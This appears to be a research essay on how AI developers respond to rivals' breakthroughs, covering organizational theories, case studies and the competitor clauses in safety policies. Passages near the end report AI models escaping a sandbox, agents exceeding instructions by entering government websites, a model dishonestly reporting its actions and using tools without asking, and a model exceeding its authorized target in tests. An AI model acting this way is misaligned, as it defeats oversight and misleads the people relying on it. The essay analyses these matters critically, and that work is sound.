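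The weightlifters fit the left-hand prediction for large gaps, since those far behind took less risk than those just behind the leaders. But a target can apparently encourage risk even without a race. In Ref and colleagues' experiments, participants put more money into a risky option when their firm's target was higher, although they had no rival to beat.

It is harder to say why mutual fund managers took more risk when they trailed their colleagues. They may have been making a calculated attempt to keep their jobs, or reacting to the prospect of losing them. A researcher could learn more by comparing companies that dismiss only the worst manager with companies that pay everyone according to results. If trailing managers gambled just as much where nobody faced dismissal, the contest for jobs could not be the main reason.

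When a trailing firm stops taking risks, it can be hard to tell whether it has rationally given up or frozen. A firm that has given up should stop spending on the race and move its people and money elsewhere. A frozen firm is more likely to keep spending on its familiar approach, as Nokia did with its phones, while its managers consult fewer people. Records of how managers reached the decision would help distinguish the two, especially estimates of the odds that they wrote down before they knew the result.

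With two changes, the AI race experiment could provide a direct test. Fernández Domingos and Han offered the same winner's prize in all three groups, so they couldn't see how players behave when winning matters less. A new version could pay the runner-up nothing in some races and 90 units in others. It could also apply the setback risk to both players, so that choosing Unsafe is still risky for a player who has no hope of winning. If trailing players still chose Unsafe more often when second place paid 90 units, the prize for winning would be a poor explanation.

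## What does each theory predict for an AI developer when a rival breaks through?

A breakthrough here means releasing a model that is clearly more capable than anything competitors offer. To predict how a competitor will respond, a researcher has to know what the competitor was aiming for and how close it is to failing. AI developers have several plausible targets, and a researcher who chooses one after seeing the response can make almost any theory fit, so the predictions below come before any actual cases.

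### What a developer might aim for

One possible target is a score on a capability index. For example, the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other possible targets are revenue, the number of users and the position of one particular rival.

A developer can trail on one of these measures and lead on another. The following figures for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, come from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026):

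| Measure (autumn 2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best public model | about 174 | about 174 |
| Annualized revenue, each company's own accounting | $50 billion | $71 billion |
| Annualized revenue, Anthropic's accounting | $70 billion | $71 billion |
| Flagship model's share of business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp | 13% | 8% |

Annualized revenue is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain such sales. Depending on the accounting, OpenAI was therefore either level with Anthropic or about 30% behind at the end of September. Mills reports that the $70 billion figure exists because investors wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic, so at least some investors judge OpenAI against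 one named rival.

Usage data give a different picture again. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) cites estimates that ChatGPT's share of US prompts across seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from 17% to 30%. ChatGPT's managers therefore had a large shortfall if they compared its June share with its January share, but none if they compared it with Gemini's, which was still much lower.

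The usual formula for a historical aspiration, a running average of past results, works badly for companies growing as fast as OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. It then reached about $50 billion and stayed there for two months, leaving it about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The internal target was therefore around $62 billion. The formula would show no shortfall, because revenue was at its highest level so far and an average of past results can't exceed the highest of them.

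A fair test would use a target the developer's executives stated before the rival's release, and keep to it even if another target fit the outcome better.

### How close a developer is to failure

A developer inside a large, profitable company can survive a failed model. Alphabet, Google's parent, had an operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its shared AI research cost $7.7 billion in the same quarter. But the people who run an AI division can lose their budget or their jobs long before the company is in danger, so their own survival point may be much closer than the company's.

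The parent's profits also overstate its slack, because it has already promised much of the money. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has $924.4 billion in purchase commitments, nearly six years of operating income at the third-quarter rate, although some of the commitments are for things other than AI, such as video rights. Google plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), so even a rich parent may want outside money.

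A developer that depends on investors fails when it can't pay its bills and nobody will provide more money. OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion in 2026, so it could continue for almost three years at that rate. But Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments to buy computing power at about $750 billion, or 15 times its annualized revenue. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought.

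Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and it was close to covering its operating costs, with a loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The danger comes from its contracts. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from usage-based sales, which shrink as soon as customers use less. A single equipment lease will cost it about $125 billion over five years, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on other agreements. A large computing contract is therefore a bet on growth that also raises the survival point, because the company needs more revenue to stay in business.

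Investors can raise the survival point too. Suppose a developer aims for $60 billion in revenue and earns $50 billion. If it could survive on $20 billion because investors would cover the rest, its managers' attention would switch to survival only when revenue fell below $40 billion, halfway between the survival point and the target. At $50 billion, they still focus on the target. If investors then become nervous and the developer needs $46 billion to pay its bills, the switching level rises to $53 billion. March and Shapira's model now predicts caution, although revenue hasn't changed. A rival's breakthrough could cause this by itself if investors conclude that they have backed the wrong company.

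### Five predictions

Imagine a developer whose coding model was among the best until a rival released one that can finish much longer tasks.

Problemistic search theory predicts that the developer will try quick fixes close to its existing product, since managers look for solutions near the symptom first. In the weeks after the breakthrough, it would cut prices, raise usage limits, copy a popular feature or give its current model extra training on coding. It would try an unfamiliar design only after these fixes fell short. An immediate move to an untested approach would count against the theory.

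Prospect theory predicts that the developer will make larger bets as the gap widens, because its managers experience being behind as a loss. It might stake a growing share of its cash on one uncertain project, such as a training run with an unproven method. The share matters more than the dollar amount, since a fast-growing company signs larger contracts every year anyway. If the developer had staked as large a share while it was leading, the gap would not explain the bet.

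Threat-rigidity theory predicts that the developer would centralize control and rely more on its familiar method. The chief executive would take over decisions that research teams used to make, cancel side projects and consult fewer people outside the inner circle. The developer might also buy far more computing power to train a larger version of the same kind of model. In the accounts, this spending would look like risk-taking, much as it did when newspapers spent heavily on websites and filled them with content from the printed paper. To distinguish it from the gamble that prospect theory predicts, a researcher needs to know how the developer used the computing power and who took part in the decision. Setting up several teams to pursue competing approaches would be evidence against rigidity.

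March and Shapira's model predicts that, of two developers with the same gap, the one with ample funds will expand its research and the one near failure will cut projects, give up computing contracts or look for a buyer. A developer's response should also change soon after its funding does, for example when a funding round collapses. The model would be wrong if a developer that could barely pay its staff staked its remaining money on one huge training run.

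Models of rational racing predict that laggards within reach of the leader will take risks and that distant ones will give up. A distant laggard would stop training its most expensive models and specialize, or build products on a competitor's model. Researchers would have to define "within reach" in advance, perhaps as matching what the leader had released six months earlier. The prediction also depends on what second place is worth. Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford, an Anthropic shareholder, expects that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier", as Ya Libnan reports. But OpenAI earns revenue at a rate of $50 billion a year without ranking first in revenue. If second place keeps paying this well, laggards have less reason to gamble for first.

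Three of the theories make different predictions about when a developer will gamble:

| Situation | Prospect theory | March and Shapira | Rational racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap can be closed, ample funds | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| Gap can be closed, near failure | Gamble | Caution | Gamble |
| Gap too large, ample funds | Gamble | Gamble | Give up |
| Gap too large, near failure | Gamble | Caution | Give up |

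(The last column assumes that coming first is worth much more than coming second.)

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have strong models and a lot of money, so if one of them fell behind now, it would probably be in the first row. A bold response would fit all three theories equally well, so it wouldn't help us choose between them. Developers that are short of money or far behind would be a better test, although they attract less attention.

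### Computing power and safety tests

A developer can respond to a rival's breakthrough by buying more computing power or by shortening the safety tests on its next model, and both are risky. Computing power costs billions of dollars and may take years to deliver, and if the bet fails, the losses fall mainly on the developer's own investors and lenders. Cutting a safety test from six weeks to two costs nothing and brings the release forward by a month. If the shorter test misses a serious flaw that the full test would have found, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

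Suppose an early release would earn the developer an extra $500 million but add a 1% chance of an accident that does $200 billion of damage. The developer could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt. Its expected loss is $200 million, so the early release looks profitable. The expected total damage is $2 billion, four times the gain.

The example is invented, but real companies also face a limit on what they can pay. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that an AI incident could cause more harm than insurers could pay for, according to Franzen. It also warned that its models could develop capabilities faster than it could evaluate them and put adequate safeguards in place. Competitive pressure to release sooner would make this problem worse.

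Shortening a test fits problemistic search well, since it is a quick fix within the existing process. It is most tempting when a few weeks could decide whether the developer reaches its target, much as Madsen found that airlines had the most accidents when they were close to their targets. Rational racing likewise predicts shorter tests only where the time saved could change the order of the race. March and Shapira's model makes no clear prediction, because the outcome depends on whether managers think an accident or a late release is more likely to ruin them.

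Threat rigidity could even leave testing time unchanged. Managers who fall back on routine might run the usual tests on a new kind of model, even though those tests cannot detect its new abilities. A researcher who measured only testing time would therefore see no effect.

The two kinds of risk can also move in opposite directions. A developer that runs short of money may cancel a computing contract, which lowers its financial risk, and in the same month shorten its safety tests, which raises the risk to users. Researchers should therefore measure financial bets and safety decisions separately.

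### Why the theories may fit poorly

There are very few frontier AI developers. The average correlation in *Unfinished business* is −0.076, which is so weak that a study would need roughly 1,350 independent observations for an 80% chance of detecting it. Collecting that many from five developers, observed every quarter, would take almost 70 years, and the observations would not be independent because the developers react to one another. Case studies can show how a particular developer decided, but they can't establish an average response.

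The targets also move much faster than in the industries that earlier researchers studied. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026 and announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28. By November 18, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks AI models, was reporting on a third model, Gemini 4 Neon. Most studies of shortfalls use annual accounts, which would merge all three models into one data point. A developer that signs a computing contract in November may be responding to something that happened in spring, or may not be responding to a rival at all.

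Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place earlier in 2026 with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. By November, a developer still at 161 would have been 13 points behind, so its shortfall against rivals would have grown even though its own performance had not declined.

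A one-point lead may not be real. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Google's older Gemini 3 Pro runs from about 151.5 to 158.4. Managers could react strongly to a gap that is only measurement error, or dismiss a real gap as error.

Leaders may also feel behind. They cannot see competitors' unreleased models, and Parekh reports that OpenAI has an internal model that is better at predicting text than anything it sells. A leader may also measure itself against a goal that nobody has reached. Anthropic's prospectus describes its long-term aim as a "country of geniuses in a data center", and every developer falls short of that standard. If leaders and laggards both believe they are behind, comparing them will reveal little about the effect of a shortfall.

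Finally, the theories concern losses to the firm or its managers. An injury to a stranger counts as a loss only if customers, courts or regulators make the firm pay for it. Franzen notes that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for specified claims, so a developer bears part of the risk. But a theory that correctly predicts how careful a developer will be with its own money could still be wrong about how careful it will be with other people's safety.

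## What have AI developers done after a rival's breakthrough?

After a rival's breakthrough, AI developers have mostly moved staff to the threatened product, postponed other projects and sped up work already under way. Examples of developers staking more money because they had fallen behind are much harder to find. The clearest sign that a developer planned to accept more risk in its releases comes from Google in early 2023. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI instead held back models that might have strengthened their positions.

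Release dates and company statements are public. Accounts of what happened inside these companies usually come from leaked documents or unnamed employees, so they deserve less weight.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had developed similar language models, including LaMDA, but had not opened a chatbot to the public. It was therefore behind in products more than in technology, and no benchmark measured the gap. Google worried that people might ask a chatbot instead of using its search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022).

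Alphabet also reported about a third less profit for the last quarter of 2022 than a year earlier. ChatGPT was only a month old when that quarter ended, so it can't have been the main cause of the drop. But a researcher with only the accounts would see a shortfall followed by a bold response, and might wrongly connect the two.

Google declared a "code red" and reassigned several departments to develop and release AI products, according to unnamed sources cited in ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. In public, its executives were still cautious about adding new AI features. Alphabet announced in January 2023 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, so Google was moving resources toward AI while the company as a whole was shrinking.

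The evidence on safety comes from an internal Google presentation that The New York Times reviewed. Google had set up a fast-track process, the "Green Lane", to push the employees who check AI products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. The company would also look for ways to let the teams developing AI conduct their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted in releases.

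The plan to recalibrate is direct evidence that Google meant to take more risk, but the presentation doesn't show how much more. A faster review can be just as thorough. For example, if a product waits six weeks for a review that takes two, a company can save a month by shortening the queue. Letting developers review their own work is more worrying, because the people who want to release the product then decide whether it is ready.

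Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on March 21. The first version used LaMDA, so Google was responding with technology it already had. Google said outside testers would try Bard first and help check its quality and safety. But an example in the launch publicity contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet's share price dropped sharply. The error suggests haste, though a long safety review might have missed it too.

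### US developers after DeepSeek's R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Its main advantage was cost. BGR, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 for a fraction of what OpenAI's o1 had cost and had let anyone download it. OpenAI was therefore behind on cost and openness but ahead on capability, because it had unveiled a stronger model, o3, in December 2024.

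OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called DeepSeek's R1 impressive for its price and promised "much better models". The Hill reported that he also said "we will pull up some releases". Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* took this to mean that OpenAI would fast-track releases.

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller version of o3, on January 31, eleven days after R1 came out. Altman had already announced on January 17 that the model was final and would ship in about two weeks, so R1 does not explain the release date. R1 may have affected what OpenAI offered with the model or how the company presented it.

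The large investments were also planned too early to be a response. On January 3, Microsoft had published its plan to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data center project of up to $500 billion, on January 21, but they could not have planned a project of that size in a day. Investors reacted much more strongly than the developers did. The chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on January 27, as investors wondered whether cheaper models would reduce the demand for chips.

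R1 did affect OpenAI's thinking about open models, the issue on which it was furthest behind. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), Altman said the company needed a new open-source strategy. But OpenAI moved slowly. It released publicly downloadable models in August 2025, a little over six months later, after Altman postponed a planned July release to allow more safety tests.

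OpenAI also investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly trained its models on output from OpenAI's models. A company can more easily deny that it has fallen behind if it believes its rival copied it. But the complaint may have been justified, and Altman played it down.

### OpenAI's code red after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and it beat ChatGPT on some benchmarks. Gemini had gained 200 million users in three months, according to *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* (Edwards, 2025). ChatGPT still had more users, but its lead was shrinking.

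On December 1, Altman told employees in a memo that improving ChatGPT was now a "code red". Two news organizations saw the memo, and company executives later discussed it openly, so this episode is better documented than Google's. According to Android Authority's summary, Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. OpenAI put off advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and AI agents for shopping and health. Altman wrote that the company would not scrap these projects, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

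PPC Land, which covers the advertising business, reported that OpenAI was delaying advertising and other revenue initiatives to concentrate on the everyday experience of using ChatGPT. The delay was short, since OpenAI announced in mid-January that it would begin testing advertisements.

GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been building the model "for many months" and that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. Selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks.

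If "several weeks" means at least three, those customers had GPT-5.2 by November 20, two days after Gemini 3 came out and eleven days before the memo. OpenAI therefore can't have built the model in response to Gemini 3. It could still have moved up the release, and Simo had an obvious reason to deny that the company had rushed.

OpenAI's figures showed that GPT-5.2 had overtaken Gemini 3 Pro. On GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Independent results were closer. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that the two models tied at 62 on a coding index compiled by Artificial Analysis.

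Evidence about safety testing is limited. Simo told reporters that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reports that the day before GPT-5.2 was released, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk and would set up an advisory group of cybersecurity experts. Neither statement shows how long anyone tested GPT-5.2. The short interval since GPT-5.1 doesn't show this either, because a company can test one model while it finishes another.

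### Apple and the delayed Siri

Apple is the best candidate for a company that responded rigidly. In June 2024, it presented a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would use users' personal information and carry out tasks inside other apps. In March 2025, it said the work would take longer than expected. By then, OpenAI and Google had assistants that could hold long conversations, but Siri could not.

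Apple had announced the target itself, so we know what its managers were aiming for. But it had no financial shortfall. Its revenue reached a record of about $416 billion in fiscal 2025, and people kept buying iPhones even though Siri was weak.

Apple did not join the race to build data centers. Its capital spending was about $13 billion in that fiscal year, while Alphabet's was about $91 billion in calendar 2025. Apple did change its AI leadership. News reports based on unnamed sources said that it moved Siri to another executive in March 2025, and in December Apple announced that its head of AI, John Giannandrea, would retire. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini models. Apple said that after a careful evaluation it had found Google's technology the most capable.

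A firm that freezes keeps using its familiar method and ignores signs that the method is failing. Apple's delay fits this description for a time, since Apple first tried to repair its own system and then to rebuild it. But Apple's executives appear to have received the bad news. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, said publicly in June 2025 that the first design could not reach the quality Apple wanted, and the company eventually bought the technology from a competitor. At Nokia, by contrast, bad news about software often didn't reach top managers.

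Apple was also cautious in withholding features that did not work reliably. Missing the release date embarrassed the company, which had already advertised the new Siri with its phones, but releasing unreliable features might have been worse.

Licensing a model makes sense for a company that earns its money from devices. Suppose that developing a competitive model would cost Apple $10 billion a year, licensing one would cost $1 billion, and either would protect iPhone sales equally well. Apple should then buy the license unless it thinks that depending on Google will eventually cost it more than $9 billion a year. That dependence is a real risk because Google also develops Android, which competes with the iPhone. Still, the public evidence points to a slow but sensible decision. Showing rigidity would require evidence that Apple's executives had refused to consider outside models before 2025,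 or that employees had been afraid to report the problems.

### Scoring the predictions

The table compares these four episodes with the five predictions. "Unclear" means that the evidence is missing or that the prediction doesn't apply well.

| Episode | Problemistic search | Prospect theory | Threat rigidity | March and Shapira | Rational racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google after ChatGPT | Fits | Unclear | Mostly against | Fits | Fits |
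| OpenAI after R1 | Fits | Unclear | Against | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI after Gemini 3 | Fits | No support | Partly fits | Fits | Fits |
| Apple and Siri | Fits | Against | Mostly against | Against | Fits |

Problemistic search, which predicts that firms try the nearest remedy first, fits these responses best. Google released a chatbot based on a model it already had. OpenAI promised to bring forward models it had nearly finished, and during its code red it worked on speed and reliability. Apple tried to fix its own system before it looked outside the company. However, this is weak evidence for the theory, because almost any sensible company would do the same, whether or not it had an aspiration level.

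Prospect theory has less support. Google planned to take more risk in its releases, which loosely fits the theory, but there is no sign that it staked a larger share of its money on an uncertain project. OpenAI signed its largest computing contracts before Gemini 3 came out, when most people thought it was leading, so falling behind cannot explain these enormous bets. Apple stayed behind for more than a year without making a large bet.

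The code red is the closest match for threat rigidity. The chief executive set a single priority, postponed side projects and directed people to the company's most familiar product. But a well-run company would also respond to an urgent problem this way, and Simo described the code red as a way to "marshal resources in one particular area". Outsiders can't tell whether managers also consulted fewer people or ignored unfamiliar information. Other responses fit less well. Google's plan to let development teams review their own work would have moved some decisions away from the center, and after R1, Altman publicly questioned one of OpenAI's habits.

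The advertising delay gives March and Shapira's model some unexpected support. OpenAI was losing money, and managers who feared for its survival would probably have hurried to sell advertisements. Altman postponed them to improve the product, which suggests that he was focused on the target rather than survival. The model fails for Apple, which had plenty of money and missed a target it had set in public, but did not gamble.

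Rational racing explains why Apple behaved differently from OpenAI and Google. Apple was far behind in building models and did not need to win that race, so it built its product on a competitor's model, as the theory predicts for a distant laggard. But it is easy to call a firm a distant laggard in hindsight. Meta, which reorganized its AI work after its Llama 4 models disappointed, might have looked like one in 2025. By September 2026, its Muse Spark 1.3 ranked above OpenAI's newest model on one index.

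These cases are also a biased sample. Reporters write about a code red because it is dramatic, but rarely about a developer that saw a rival's model and carried on as before. If developers ignored six of ten such breakthroughs, reports on only the other four would make the industry look far more reactive than it is.

### Models that Anthropic and OpenAI held back

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. It gave selected organizations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting such weaknesses that a general release would be dangerous.

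Anthropic's published test results put Mythos Preview ahead of its competitors' public models, so restricting its release was restraint by a leader. Models of rational racing predict such restraint while the lead is secure. A restricted release also has commercial advantages, because it requires less computing power and draws attention to the model's abilities. By November, Anthropic had made restricted access permanent in another form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in these fields must apply for Mythos.

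OpenAI's restraint came in several steps. In June, the US government asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In August, the company slowed its training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

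OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The reasons were an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach "Critical", a threshold for dangerous cybersecurity abilities.

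OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its training and testing for safety, which requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses. It did this while competitors were catching up or already ahead.

The slowdown was brief for users. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after it published this account, and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later in September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described the pace as breakneck. In the week before September 28, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization.

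On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model could complete more difficult tasks without help but did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes pushed ahead or used outside tools without asking the user.

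These reasons come from a named official, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, rather than from anonymous sources. OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Beaumont (2026) called the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, and Zeff reported that the company would concentrate on making future models safer. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI gave up this version but kept developing the series.

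### Was OpenAI ahead when it held back?

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Independent results were mixed. The first two rows below come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the last two from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
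|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 |
| Epoch index, software engineering only | 164 | 167 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 66 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67 | 70 |

A secure lead can't explain OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI held first place on Epoch's overall index until November, so it was leading on that measure at the time, but its two-point lead was small compared with the uncertainty in such scores. On the other three measures, OpenAI was behind Anthropic and chose not to release a model that would probably have narrowed the gap.

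The best explanation may be a shortfall in safety. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and so used a historical aspiration for honesty and obedience instead of profit. That standard was high. In a test that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face incident, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A successor could be safer than most earlier models and still be less safe than GPT-6 Astra.

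The case also resembles Gaba and Greve's finding that less profitable airlines were more likely to sell an aircraft type after a serious accident. OpenAI was losing money and had just been through several public incidents. Its managers may have decided that another incident would threaten the company more than a late release would. A single company can't confirm the pattern, but the parallel is clearer here than in the code red.

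Other pressures also favored delay. The government had already asked OpenAI to slow one release, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Computing power was also scarce, and a company that can't serve more customers loses less by postponing a model. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

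Altman also discussed a voluntary pause that competitors would join, according to the same report, which makes sense if he thought pausing alone would put OpenAI at a disadvantage. In a joint article with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, he later argued that common safety standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. A TechCrunch report, relayed by 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), adds that OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by six weeks, and said no safety incident had caused the delay.

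Outside experts welcomed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra but did not want to rely on companies to make such decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight, because these decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more skeptical and thought that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less actually changes.

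OpenAI lost one release and some time because of its September decision, but it was competing for first place again within two months. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the same month Anthropic released Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) identifies these two models as the leaders on Epoch's index.

### What employees report

Some employees doubt that the restraint will last. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

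Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. If the employees are right, they and the executives fear different things, as employees and executives did at Nokia. Unlike Nokia's employees, who hid bad news from their superiors, these employees seem to be raising it, even with reporters.

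These accounts are evidence of what some employees expect, not evidence that anyone has already cut a safety test short to catch a rival. Two dozen people are also a small and probably unrepresentative sample of two large companies, since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But employees who know about a rushed test may be unable to discuss it publicly, so a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none have occurred.

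OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even when doing so was costly, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The escape of an unreleased model from OpenAI's sandbox over the summer supports that last point. A company can postpone every launch and still endanger outsiders through the models it trains and tests to keep up with its rivals.

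## Do AI developers' safety policies allow them to relax when a rival moves ahead?

The published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contain provisions that let the company consider its competitors when deciding how careful to be. Most of these provisions apply when a competitor has been careless or when a dangerous ability already exists elsewhere. Only one, in Anthropic's policy, depends on who is ahead.

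Written policies are useful evidence because companies adopt them before they know what a competitor will release, whereas an executive who explains a rushed release afterwards can pick the most flattering reason. A policy shows which reasons the company wanted to be able to use. It doesn't show what the company will do, and the company can rewrite it.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organization METR, describes these policies as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced AI at an acceptable level. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic's first policy dates from September of that year. One common element METR lists is a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before adequate protections are ready. A company that keeps this commitment may have to stop while its competitors continue.

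### Three reasons to relax

A company might relax its safeguards because a competitor is ahead, because a competitor is less careful, or because the danger already exists and one more model would add little to it. Performance-feedback theory applies only to the first reason, because only that one involves a shortfall against a social aspiration.

If a competitor released a model that was much better than OpenAI's and had stronger safeguards, OpenAI would have fallen behind, but it couldn't point to a careless competitor. If a small developer far behind OpenAI released a model that could help people make biological weapons and had no safeguards, OpenAI would still be ahead, but it could argue that its competitor was careless and that the danger already existed.

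The table compares the relevant provisions in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

| Provision | Trigger | Conditions | Who decides | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A competitor develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI confirms this, overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Public acknowledgment, with information to support the claim of stronger safeguards |
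| Anthropic, loss of lead | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | None beyond that judgment | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Regular risk reports |
| Anthropic, small added risk | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic argues that its own models add relatively little | A comparison with competitors and an account of the benefits of continuing | Also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument plays a major role | The comparison, the benefits and Anthropic's efforts to promote regulation |
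| Google DeepMind | Another public model has similar abilities and weaker protections | The remaining risk is acceptable | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | No duty to announce that a competitor's model affected the decision |

### OpenAI and the careless competitor

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented its provision as one of several improvements. The same update moved persuasion out of the framework and dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels. It kept "high", for abilities that could make existing dangers worse, and "critical", for abilities that could create new dangers.

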